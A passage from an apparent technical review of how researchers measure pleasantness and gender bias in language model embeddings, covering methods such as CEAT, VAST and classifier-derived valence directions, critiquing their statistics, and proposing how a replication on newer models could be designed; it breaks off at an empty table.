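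Some of May and colleagues' results were also inconsistent. One test measures whether men are associated with mathematics and women with the arts, and another replaces mathematics with science. The two should give similar results, and in averaged GloVe vectors they did. In BERT, the mathematics test gave a p-value of 0.00001 and the science test 0.14. The first GPT model reversed the pattern, with 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. May and colleagues suggested that the sentence templates might carry more meaning than they appear to, or that cosine similarity might be the wrong measure for these models.

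A sentence vector also mixes the word of interest with the rest of the template. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used only the vector of the inserted word. One of their tests compared how strongly male and female names were associated with pleasantness, with positive numbers indicating a stronger association for male names. In one BERT model, the result was 0.69 for names encoded without a sentence, 0.68 for whole-sentence vectors and −0.44 for the vectors of names within sentences. The whole-sentence result was statistically significant and the −0.44 was not, but the choice of vector still changed the direction of the measured association for the same model and words.

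Husse and Spitz repeated these experiments in *Mind Your Bias* (2022) and found a programming error. The original code for ELMo had retrieved vectors for characters instead of words, and Tan and Celis had built on the same code. The error had hidden much of the bias in ELMo. Fixing it raised the difference in pleasantness between flowers and insects from 0.42 to 1.18 for sentence vectors and from 0.01 to 1.24 for word vectors.

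The error does not explain the odd results for BERT. Husse and Spitz ran eight association tests with both kinds of vector and correlated the scores. The scores agreed fairly well in four of the five models, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84, but the correlation in BERT was −0.44. They recommend word vectors, which generally gave larger effects that were more often significant. For tests of gender, they also recommend using terms such as "woman" rather than first names, because names carry information about ethnicity, age and religion.

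### Pooling over many contexts

Templates cover only a handful of artificial sentences. In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) replaced them with Reddit comments from 2014. For their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), they collected comments containing each word of a WEAT and computed the word's vector in each comment. They then drew one vector at random for every word, calculated an ordinary WEAT effect size, and repeated both steps 10,000 times.

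The result is a whole distribution of effect sizes, which shows how much an association depends on context. To summarize it, Guo and Caliskan used a random-effects model, a method that medical researchers use to combine trials whose true effects may differ. The combined effect size is a weighted average:

combined d = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²).

Here dᵢ is the effect size from draw i, Vᵢ is the variance of the word scores within that draw, and σ² is the estimated variance between draws. If three draws give effect sizes of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.1, with weights of 2, 2 and 1, the combined effect size is (1.6 + 1.0 − 0.1) / 5 = 0.5.

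This method makes statistical significance almost meaningless. The standard error is the square root of 1 / Σ vᵢ, so it shrinks with every draw, and the researcher chooses the number of draws. Ten times as many draws cut it to about a third. Nearly all the p-values that Guo and Caliskan report are below 10⁻³⁰, and in one test an effect size of 0.01 was significant. Five of their tests were significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000. More draws make the average over Reddit comments more precise, but they add no new words to the test, so they cannot show that the result would hold for other pleasant words or names.

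The method also has the problems of cosine similarity, which Guo and Caliskan applied to the top layer of each transformer. Musical instruments should be more pleasant than weapons, as they were in every static embedding that Charlesworth and colleagues trained. CEAT showed this difference in ELMo (1.56), BERT (0.94) and the first GPT model (1.12), but in GPT-2 weapons came out as slightly more pleasant (−0.27). GPT-2 also showed the weakest social biases overall, so Guo and Caliskan called it the least biased of the four models and suggested that its vectors adapt so closely to their context that general stereotypes fade. But since the test did not detect the expected difference between instruments and weapons in GPT-2, it may have missed stereotypes there too.

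Husse and Spitz found the same weakness in BLOOM, a model from 2022. CEAT showed no significant gender bias in it, with effect sizes of 0.00 on both gender tests, but the effect size for flowers and insects was also only 0.08. For most other models and tests, their results were close to those of Guo and Caliskan. But two tests in GPT-2 changed direction, which they attribute to using full compound words where the original study had shortened them.

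### VAST and the removal of dominant components

A researcher who finds no bias in a model needs to know whether the measurement could have detected it. ValNorm, which Toney-Wails and Caliskan introduced in 2021, provides such a check. It calculates the valence of words that people have rated for pleasantness, using SC-WEAT and the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words of the original WEAT, and correlates the results with the human ratings. The correlation is as high as 0.88 for static embeddings. Wolfe and Caliskan adapted ValNorm to transformers as the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test (VAST).

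VAST places each rated word in four kinds of context. One is a random Reddit comment, and another is the neutral template "This is" followed by the word. The other two are templates that match or contradict the word's rating. For a very pleasant word, the aligned context is "It is very pleasant to think of" and the misaligned context is "It is very unpleasant to think of", each followed by the word. If a vector mainly represents the word, its score should change little between contexts.

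In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the random, neutral and misaligned contexts gave nearly identical scores in layer 8. By layer 11, the score was 0.76 in the neutral context but only 0.55 in the misaligned one, so the vectors had taken on some of the valence of the surrounding sentence. In the top layer, scores fell sharply, even in the neutral context, where the score was 0.32. A clashing context could not explain the drop in the neutral context, which led Wolfe and Caliskan to the eight large coordinates.

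They removed the influence of these coordinates with principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The procedure subtracts the average vector m from each vector v, and then subtracts whatever lies along the top components p₁ to p₈, each of length 1:

v′ = (v − m) − Σ [(v − m) · pₖ] pₖ.

After this step, the top layer's score in the neutral context rose from 0.32 to 0.76. Wolfe and Caliskan then ran the ten association tests from the original WEAT paper on the same layer, and eight showed stronger stereotypes than before. GPT-2's apparent lack of bias was therefore at least partly due to measurement error.

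Wolfe and Caliskan used the removed components to predict whether a sentence was grammatical and whether the next word would be a noun, and they worked well for both. The model evidently uses them to predict the next word. Removing them leaves vectors that are easier to interpret but differ from those the model uses.

The researcher also chooses how many components to remove. Some effect sizes changed with this number, especially for names. A researcher can choose the number that gives the best score on ordinary words, but it may not be the right one for comparing women and men.

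VAST also revealed a problem with rare words. Models split words outside their vocabulary into pieces, and GPT-2 represents these words poorly. Words that it keeps whole scored 0.70 in the input layer, before any processing, while split words scored at most 0.46, in layer 8. A test that compares a common word with a rare one may therefore measure the rare word less accurately.

### A valence direction from a classifier

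Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues wanted to measure valence in the top layer without removing anything. They gave each model the same 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words one at a time, each preceded only by a start-of-text marker. They then trained a linear support vector classifier on the vectors. This classifier places a flat boundary (a line, in two dimensions) between two groups, as far as possible from the nearest members of both. The vector at right angles to the boundary, called the normal vector, points from the unpleasant side to the pleasant side and is used as the valence direction u.

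The valence of any other vector v is its projection onto this direction:

s(v) = (v · u) / (u · u).

In an invented example with two dimensions, the pleasant word nearest to the boundary is "love" at (4, 3), and the nearest unpleasant word is "prison" at (1, −1). The best boundary is the line midway between these two points, at right angles to the line that joins them. The direction from "prison" to "love" is u = (4 − 1, 3 − (−1)) = (3, 4), so u · u = 25.

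Now suppose that "person" has the vector (5, 2) in a sentence with "affluent" and (2, 1) in the same sentence with "destitute". The projections are

(5 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 25 = 0.92 and (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 25 = 0.40,

so "affluent" makes "person" more pleasant by 0.52. The usual formula for a projection divides by the length of u, which is 5, rather than by u · u. It would give 4.6 and 2.0, five times as much for every vector. This makes no difference to the effect size d, because the standard deviation is also five times as large.

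Zero has no special meaning on this scale. The midpoint between "love" and "prison", (2.5, 1), has a projection of 0.46, so the classifier would place "person" in the "destitute" sentence on the unpleasant side, although its projection of 0.40 is positive. In GPT-Neo, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues found negative average projections for "person" with all 24 descriptive words they tried, including "smart" (−0.65) and "affluent" (−0.42). This does not mean that GPT-Neo represents smart people as unpleasant, because only the differences between projections are informative, such as the one between "affluent" and "destitute" (−1.48).

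The classifier can cope with large coordinates because a coordinate that is equally large for pleasant and unpleasant words does not help separate them. But success on the 50 training words proves very little, because a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can almost always separate 50 points perfectly, even with random labels. The direction also has to work on words outside the training set.

### ValNorm scores for five models

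To check the direction, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues calculated ValNorm scores at every layer, once with cosine similarity and once with the classifier. They used 399 English words that college students had rated for pleasantness in the 1980s. The table shows both scores for the top layer, where the researchers later measured bias, and the classifier's best score in any layer.

| Model | Cosine, top layer | Classifier, top layer | Classifier, best layer |
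|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.87 (layer 16 of 24) |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.66 (layer 4 of 12) |
| T5 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 (layer 4 of 12) |
| ALBERT | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.89 (input layer) |
| XLNet | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.82 (layer 4 of 12) |

In the top layer, the classifier did better than cosine similarity in all five models. The improvement was largest in XLNet and smallest in T5, where cosine similarity already worked well. The classifier performed worst in RoBERTa, where its measurements had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ratings and so accounted for only about 23% of their variation. RoBERTa's results for social groups are therefore less reliable than those of GPT-Neo or T5.

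None of the models represented valence best in its top layer. The top-layer embedding of "person" reflects the surrounding words most strongly but gives a less accurate measurement of valence, most of all in RoBERTa and ALBERT.

### Why a good score does not validate a gender test

A high ValNorm score shows that a direction separates words like "love" from words like "vomit". The 399 words are mostly very pleasant or very unpleasant, so even a rough measure can put them in about the right order. The difference between "woman" and "man" is much smaller, so an error too small to affect the score could create or reverse that difference.

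For example, suppose that a classifier has learned a direction along which a word's score is its true valence plus 0.3 times its "femaleness". If true valence has a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary words, femaleness has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated, the scores will correlate with true valence at about 0.99. But if "woman" and "man" have the same valence and a femaleness of 1 and −1, "woman" will still score 0.6 higher, and an almost perfect ValNorm score would not reveal this error.

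Such a lean is plausible because the training words have gender associations. The pleasant words include "gentle" and "family", and the unpleasant ones include "kill", "assault" and "prison". Rozado found that in static embeddings this list as a whole did not lean toward either gender along his main gender direction. But a support vector classifier's boundary depends on the words nearest to it, and those few words may be unbalanced even if the whole list is balanced.

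According to Wolfe and Caliskan, Toney-Wails and Caliskan found that the valence of ordinary words in static embeddings was consistent across embedding methods, languages and historical periods, while social biases were not. Two models can therefore match on the valence of "sunrise" and "cancer" but differ on the valence of words for women and men. This matters for the 2023 study, in which "male" made "person" slightly more pleasant in some models and "female" made it clearly more pleasant in T5.

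To test whether the valence direction leans toward one gender, researchers could train the classifier many times on different pleasant and unpleasant words and see whether the same gender's terms keep scoring as more pleasant. They could also check whether the valence direction is at right angles to a gender direction from the same layer. If it is not, they would still have to decide whether the overlap is an error or the association they want to measure.

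### Valence directions in current models

All these methods infer valence from geometry. A direction can match human ratings without affecting what the model writes. Timkey and van Schijndel's work suggests this, because they found a mismatch between large coordinates and important ones. Other researchers study behaviour by measuring the probability a model assigns to particular words. A third approach changes the vectors and observes the effect.

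In a technique called steering, researchers add a chosen vector to a model's internal vectors while it processes text, and compare its output with and without the addition. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) describes several recent studies of this kind. Dong and colleagues (2025) used vectors for particular emotions to adjust the emotional tone of a model's text by degrees. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influenced its preferences.

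Berg and Kaiser studied seven open-weight models, including OLMo-2-32B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built their valence vector from short first-person passages rather than single words. Of these passages, 224 were about positive states such as contentment and relief, and 224 were about negative ones such as dread and weariness. They averaged the vectors from the model's middle layer for each group and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. They then removed the ten largest principal components of the vectors for 96 neutral passages. This resembles the cleaning step in VAST, but taking the components from neutral text should reduce the risk of also removing valence.

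In their main experiment, a model described its experience of each of two places six times. The places had meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers steered the model by adding the valence vector only while it dealt with one of the zones. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. Positive steering made the model describe a zone more pleasantly and made it more likely to choose that zone.

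The model might simply have been responding to its own cheerful descriptions. In another version, therefore, it wrote all the descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it process the finished text again and added the vector only during the passages about one zone. The visible words were identical in every condition, and only the model's stored intermediate results differed. They measured preference as

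m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone),

where p is the probability of answering with that zone's name. In OLMo-2-32B, m rose steadily as the steering became more positive. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

Two sets of controls make it unlikely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. Random vectors of equal length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Vectors for meaningful contrasts unrelated to pleasantness (indoor and outdoor, large and small, fast and slow) also had smaller effects than the valence vector in the five models with a robust effect. Some of them shifted the choice the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which suggests a general preference against steering. The valence vector's effect followed the sign and strength of the steering most clearly. When the researchers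 asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed, as it should if the vector represents valence.

Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of training. The valence vectors were almost identical across versions, but steering with them hardly affected the choices of the base model, which had only been trained to predict text. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, a later stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The models that Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues tested had no such training, so even a real valence difference between "male" and "female" in those models could have had little influence on any preference they expressed.

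The experiments did not involve gender, and the pleasantness of a first-person state such as relief may differ from the pleasantness of a word such as "sister". Still, one result bears on how models might evaluate people. When the passages described someone named Maya visiting the zones, steering shifted the model's own choice about as much as when the model was the visitor (ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in the three models tested). Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence attaches mainly to the zone rather than to the visitor. If valence can attach to a place in a text, it may also attach to a person or a group. Researchers could test this by replacing the two zones with a woman and a man and measuring the model's preference before and after removing the valence direction.

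## Whether "male" or "female" makes a phrase more pleasant to a model

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used their valence direction to compare how "male" and "female" affect the pleasantness of a description of a person in five models from 2019 to 2021. "Male" made the description slightly more pleasant in three models, "female" made it much more pleasant in one, and the fifth showed no difference. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on language models from 2025 and 2026 and reported which word was more pleasant.

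### The 4,096 phrases

Each phrase describes a person with one word from each of twelve pairs, always in this order: young or old, thin or fat, tall or short, smart or stupid, educated or ignorant, literate or illiterate, affluent or destitute, white or black, heterosexual or homosexual, Christian or Muslim, cisgender or transgender, and male or female. One phrase begins with "a young thin tall smart" and ends with "Christian cisgender male person".

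Two choices at twelve places give 2¹² = 4,096 phrases, and each word appears in half of them. Every phrase with "male" therefore has a twin that differs only in having "female" instead. The researchers projected the top-layer vector of "person" onto the valence direction for each phrase and calculated

d = (mean for the 2,048 "male" phrases − mean for the 2,048 "female" phrases) / standard deviation over all 4,096 phrases.

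"Person" comes last because GPT-Neo reads from left to right, so a word's vector contains information only from that word and the ones before it. The researchers tried to pair words of similar frequency, since models represent rare words less accurately. "Male" and "female" are almost equally common in English books, but "cisgender" is about twenty times rarer than "transgender". The researchers put the pairs in the order that sounded most natural. Testing every order would have taken about two trillion phrases.

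### Results for the five models

The table shows the effect sizes for six of the twelve pairs. A positive number means the first word made "person" more pleasant, and a negative number means the second word did.

| Pair | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| male / female | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | −0.01 |
| cisgender / transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
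| heterosexual / homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| affluent / destitute | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 |
| educated / ignorant | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| smart / stupid | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.48 |

The advantage of "male" was small in ALBERT, and only half of what researchers conventionally call small in GPT-Neo and RoBERTa. The advantage of "female" in T5 was large, the strongest effect of any pair in that model. The average effect size over all five models is −0.09, slightly in favour of "female", although three of them favoured "male".

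The results for transgender and homosexual people were much more consistent. In all five models, "person" was less pleasant with "transgender" than with "cisgender" (average effect size 0.60), and less pleasant with "homosexual" than with "heterosexual" (average effect size 0.42).

In this design, a pair of words accounts for d²/4 of the variance in pleasantness, because the mean of each half of the phrases lies d/2 standard deviations from the overall mean. "Male" and "female" account for 1.8% of the variance in ALBERT, 0.25% in GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, and 22% in T5. "Cisgender" and "transgender" account for 45% in ALBERT.

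The effect size for gender also depends on the other eleven pairs, because they contribute to the standard deviation. In GPT-Neo, "affluent" and "destitute" account for about 30% of the variance. Without them, the same raw difference between "male" and "female" would give an effect size of about 0.12 instead of 0.10.

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues note that the results for ALBERT, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa do not fit the women-are-wonderful effect. They suggest that the models' training text may portray women negatively, and cite Birhane and colleagues, who found misogynistic material in datasets of captioned images. This evidence is indirect because the five models learned only from text.

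They also warn that such biases could add up. People often describe women by their looks and age, so a model that associates "fat" and "old" with unpleasantness could represent women more negatively than the gender result alone suggests. But the five models did not agree on these words either. "Old" was clearly more pleasant than "young" in ALBERT and XLNet, and "thin" was clearly more pleasant than "fat" only in GPT-Neo and RoBERTa.

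### Whether the phrases measure pleasantness

The valence direction matched human ratings best in T5's top layer (a ValNorm score of 0.83) and worst in RoBERTa's (0.48). This seems to make T5's result (more pleasant with "female") the most trustworthy of the five, and RoBERTa's (more pleasant with "male") the least. But ValNorm scores come from single words, and a direction that works well on those could work badly on "person" at the end of a long phrase, which is what the experiment measures.

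The other pairs give good reason to doubt that the 0.93 for "female" measures pleasantness. Most people would presumably find "smart" more pleasant than "stupid", "educated" more pleasant than "ignorant" and "affluent" more pleasant than "destitute", so a working measurement should show all three differences. With T5, it shows none of them. "Smart" and "affluent" made no difference, and "ignorant" made "person" slightly more pleasant than "educated" did.

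Distance may be part of the explanation, because "male" or "female" comes immediately before "person", while eight words separate "person" from "smart" or "stupid". Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues suspect that the first words and the nearest ones have the most influence. However, "transgender" is only two places before "person", and it had almost no effect in T5.

GPT-Neo clearly shows all three expected differences. RoBERTa does too, although its difference for "affluent" is weak. ALBERT does not distinguish "smart" from "stupid", and XLNet does not distinguish "educated" from "ignorant". The gender difference is largest in the model that does worst on this check and only 0.10 in GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, which do best.

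### Conflicting results from GPT-Neo

The researchers ran a second experiment on GPT-Neo, the largest of the five models. They used only the pairs for race, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity and sex, but put them in every possible order. This gave 32 × 120 = 3,840 phrases, in which "male" and "female" appeared at all five positions. They then looked at the 384 most pleasant and 384 most unpleasant phrases.

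"Female" appeared in 52.9% of the most pleasant phrases and 48.4% of the most unpleasant, so this experiment slightly favoured "female". If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a d of 0.10 in favour of "male" should put "male" in about 54% of the most pleasant phrases, but it appeared in 47.1%.

The lean towards "female" is tiny. The word appeared in 203 of the 384 most pleasant phrases and 186 of the 384 most unpleasant, where an even split would give 192 in each group. A fair coin tossed 384 times would miss an even split by 11 or more over a quarter of the time. By contrast, "heterosexual" appeared in 360 of the most pleasant phrases and only one of the most unpleasant. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that "male" and "female" occurred about equally often at both extremes. This is a fair description, and it suggests that the 0.10 from the first experiment depends on the particular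 phrases.

The paper's plotted average projections for GPT-Neo also contain at least one error. Each pair divides the same 4,096 phrases into two equal halves, so the midpoint between the two averages must be the same for every pair. It is −0.945 for ten of the pairs but −0.99 for "male" and "female", so at least one of those two averages is wrong. The plot also puts "tall" slightly above "short", although the reported effect size has the opposite sign. The effect size of 0.10 may be correct, but it is so small that a minor error could reverse its direction.

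### What the small p-values mean

The p-value for "male" and "female" was below 0.001 in GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, and below 10⁻³⁰ in ALBERT and T5. With 4,096 phrases, even an effect size of about 0.05 is statistically significant.

The permutation test treats each phrase as a separate piece of evidence, but all the phrases are combinations of the same 24 words. Adding a thirteenth pair, such as "left-handed" and "right-handed", would have doubled the number of phrases to 8,192. If the effect size for gender had stayed at 0.10, the p-value would have fallen from just under 0.001 to a few in a million. But the experiment would have contained no new evidence about gender, because "male" and "female" would still have been the only gender terms.

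The p-value therefore shows that the difference is consistent within this set of phrases, but not that it would hold for "man" and "woman", for "he" and "she", or for "male" and "female" in another sentence.

### One pair of words in unusual company

"Male" and "female" are common in biology, medical forms and police reports, while people usually talk about "women", "mothers" or "girls". "Female person" is an especially unusual phrase. A difference in pleasantness between the two adjectives may reflect the kinds of text they appear in more than how a model represents women and men.

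The surrounding words are unusual too. Half of the phrases describe transgender people, half describe homosexual people, and three quarters describe people who are one or both. A quarter call the same person both educated and illiterate. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to write such phrases, since most descriptions mention only one or two characteristics.

An average over these phrases could hide opposite effects. For example, "female" might make "person" more pleasant after "transgender" and less pleasant after "cisgender". The effect sizes give some idea of how much such combinations matter. The sum of d²/4 over all twelve pairs is 87% of the variance in GPT-Neo but only 39% in T5. The rest comes from combinations of words, so the effect of "female" in T5 may vary considerably from phrase to phrase.

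### Similar tests on newer models

The study closest to a replication is *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It used the same twelve word pairs and the same kind of classifier on four chat models from 2024: Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The classifier's direction correlated well with human ratings, at 0.84 to 0.87 in three models and 0.75 in Qwen2.5.

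Zhang and colleagues first asked the model to judge whether a phrase fitted common expectations. They then asked it to check its understanding for bias and showed it the phrase again. The variance in the pleasantness of "person" was then an average of 73% lower in Mistral and 88% lower in Llama 3.1. The researchers also calculated d for each pair and discuss how its size changed, but they don't discuss whether "male" or "female" was more pleasant.

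They found that this second step sometimes increased the effect size for a particular pair, even though the overall variance fell. The effect size, d, is the raw difference divided by the standard deviation, so it can rise even when the raw difference shrinks. For example, if the variance falls by 75%, the standard deviation halves, and if the difference between "male" and "female" also falls by 40%, d rises by a fifth (0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2). A replication should therefore report raw differences as well as effect sizes.

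In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested gender and valence in 131 CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and use a transformer to process the text. Training increases the cosine similarity between the vectors of matching images and captions, so this measure suits CLIP models better than it suits models such as GPT-Neo.

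On average, the CLIP models associated women more strongly with pleasantness than men, in both text-only tests and tests that used images. But models that performed better on image tasks tended to show less of this bias towards women in the text-only tests (a correlation of −0.27). Across all the biases that Ghate and colleagues studied, the choice of training dataset mattered more than a model's size or architecture. The five models in the 2023 study had different training data, so it would not be surprising if their results differed. However, the CLIP results may not apply to models that learn from ordinary text, because CLIP models learn from short captions.

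Other recent studies are related but don't answer this question. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) measured valence for religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation but not for gender. Sharma and colleagues found that the chat models they tested mostly favoured women when judging who was to blame, but such judgments may not match the valence of a word.

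In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) measured how strongly about 100,000 words and phrases leaned male or female in twelve models, including recent ones. They found that abstract words such as "justice" tend to lean male, and used valence only as a control.

### What a decisive replication would need

A decisive replication would need many gender terms. Researchers could take human-written sentences, replace "woman" with "man", "mother" with "father" or "she" with "he", and measure the pleasantness of a neutral word elsewhere in the sentence. They should vary the distance between the gender term and that word. Words such as "mother" and "father" also carry meanings beyond gender, so researchers should report the result for each pair as well as the average.

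The uncertainty estimate should account for variation between word pairs and between sentences. Suppose ten pairs give an average effect of 0.10 in favour of the male terms, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between pairs. The standard error is 0.30 / √10, or about 0.095, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.31. Because the interval includes zero, the direction of the effect would be unclear, even if each pair appeared in thousands of sentences.

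A test of this would also need several valence directions, each trained on different words from a large set rated by people, because any one direction might lean toward one gender. Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of words matters. When they replaced older word lists with words that people had rated for valence, the variance of the effect sizes in their text-only tests fell by 34%.

The pleasant and unpleasant words should be equally abstract, because Guilbeault and Desikan found that abstractness is associated with men. In their data, the 10% of terms most associated with women had an average concreteness of 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.83 for the 10% most associated with men. If the pleasant words were more abstract than the unpleasant ones, "male" could score as more pleasant for that reason alone.

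The top layer may not be the best place to measure valence in current models. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used middle layers of Llama and Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. They built 32 directions, each from ten pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", and averaged each word's vector over four prompts. They compared the positions of 360 words on these directions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In the Llama models, the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. A replication could use a similar check to choose its layer before looking at any gender results, so that researchers couldn't search through dozens of layers until one gave the result they expected.

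Researchers should test the same sentences with word pairs that have a known answer, such as "kind" and "cruel", to check that the measurement works in those sentences. They should also test pairs that are unlikely to differ much in pleasantness, such as "left-handed" and "right-handed". If these pairs often differed by 0.10, a difference of 0.10 between "male" and "female" would mean little.

Finally, researchers would need to test whether the difference affects what the model writes. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) show one way to do this. They estimated the pleasantness of 399 words from the probabilities that Mistral-7B-Instruct assigned to pleasant and unpleasant words, and separately asked the model to rate the same words. The two measures had a correlation of 0.73. Their three models included Mistral-7B before and after chat training. A gender study that also tested both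 versions would show whether chat training changes the association.

A correlation would not establish a cause, so the study should also use steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the vectors of a word such as "piano" along the direction for one quality, then asked the model which of two opposites it associated with that word. This also changed the model's answers about other qualities, especially those with similar directions. Researchers could likewise shift "woman" and "man" along the valence direction and see whether the model's judgements of the people in a text changed. The effects may be small in large models, since steering changed the answers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only about a tenth as much as those of the 3-billion-parameter one.

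Such a study requires access to a model's internal vectors. Outside researchers can run one on open-weight models, but they would need the developer's help to study the strongest commercial models.

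## Male and female first names

Language models associate male first names more strongly with pleasantness in some tests and female names in others, depending on the model, the list of names and the choice of vector. Results are mixed even for static embeddings. Popular names were close to neutral in most of the models that Rozado tested, but in GloVe the female names on one short list are much more strongly associated with pleasantness than the male names. A name also conveys much more than gender, so a difference between male and female names can have several causes.

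### What else a name conveys

A first name can suggest ethnicity, age, religion or social class. It can also belong to someone famous or be an ordinary word, like "Frank", "Ebony" and "Jasmine" in the original WEAT's test of race and pleasantness, which Hodel and colleagues reprint. That test also has a slight gender imbalance, since 17 of the 32 European American names are male, compared with 19 of the 32 African American names. An ethnic imbalance in a gender test would distort the results more, because ethnicity usually has the larger effect.

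Researchers usually label a name by the gender of most people who have it. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that this practice raises problems of validity and ethics. Three of its authors are trans and say that automatic methods would probably misclassify their names.

### Rare names and split names

A program called a tokenizer splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common names often have their own token, while rarer names consist of several. For example, "Emily" may be a single token, while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee".

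Wolfe and Caliskan (2021, *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*) studied 3,757 US first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They counted how often each name appeared in the models' training text, or in reconstructions of it. Within each of four ethnic groups, the median male name appeared more often than the median female name in every collection of text. In the web text used to train T5, the median white male name appeared about 163,000 times, the median white female name 42,000 times and the median Black female name 17,000 times.

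The tokenizers split female names more often, as the shares of single-token names show.

| Model | White male | White female | Black male | Black female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62% | 31% | 56% | 8% |
| GPT-2 | 54% | 21% | 44% | 54% |
| T5 | 33% | 12% | 22% | 3% |
| XLNet | 59% | 26% | 53% | 16% |

The 54% for Black female names in GPT-2 may be a misprint, since the paper's text puts white male names first in every model.

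The gap persists in current models. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined 12 tokenizers, including those of GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 49.8% of the male ones were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of the female ones. After adjustment for ethnicity, length and number of bearers, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for male names. However, the number of bearers came from Florida voter records, while tokenizer vocabularies come from text. If people write about men more than women, a male name will appear in text more often than a female name with equally many bearers, which could explain much of the remaining gap.

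Models also represent rare names differently. Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit comments that mentioned someone called Taylor and replaced "Taylor" with each name in their study. They measured how similar a name's vectors were across the comments. The rarer the name, the less its vector changed from comment to comment, with correlations between frequency and similarity from −0.523 to −0.763. Yet the vectors of rare names moved further from their starting points as they passed through the model's layers. Wolfe and Caliskan interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model represents a rare name through the few contexts in which the name appeared during training.

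Splitting names into pieces may explain part of the pattern, because the pieces of a name always appear next to each other. Either way, a few passages in the training text could strongly influence the measured valence of a rare name.

### Frequency and pleasantness

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether rarer names were less pleasant, but only for non-white names. The table shows the correlations between frequency and pleasantness for two sets of attribute words. A positive number means that rarer names were less pleasant.

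| Attribute words | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | 0.492 | −0.011 | 0.020 | −0.139 |
| 8 pleasant, 8 unpleasant | −0.021 | −0.022 | 0.229 | 0.020 |

The strong correlation in BERT disappears with the shorter lists, and no other model has one as strong, so the finding depends on one model and one set of words.

Wolfe and Caliskan did not report whether female names were more or less pleasant than male names, or whether frequency affected the pleasantness of the two groups differently. Their gender tests concerned stereotypes about careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts. In BERT, more frequent female names tended to be more strongly associated with family relative to careers (a correlation of −0.553 between frequency and the association with careers). GPT-2 and T5 showed almost no such relationship.

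A name's frequency could plausibly affect its measured pleasantness, because pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A common name can therefore end up near pleasant words whatever people write about its bearers. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) adapted word2vec embeddings to tweets from each of 214 US metropolitan areas and ran a WEAT on African American and European American names. Areas where the WEAT showed more bias against Black names also showed more anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test (a correlation of 0.23). Once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets, the coefficient fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant, because the WEAT had largely measured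 how rare the names were.

### Gender and ethnicity together

Tan and Celis compared male and female names directly, first with the short lists from the original WEAT and then separately for European American and African American names. The table gives the effect sizes for the vectors of names within sentences. A positive number means male names were more pleasant than female names, and a negative number means the reverse. In the last column, which is a check, a positive number means flowers were more pleasant than insects. The table omits ELMo because of the programming error that Husse and Spitz found.

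| Model | Original WEAT names | European American names | African American names | Check: flowers and insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
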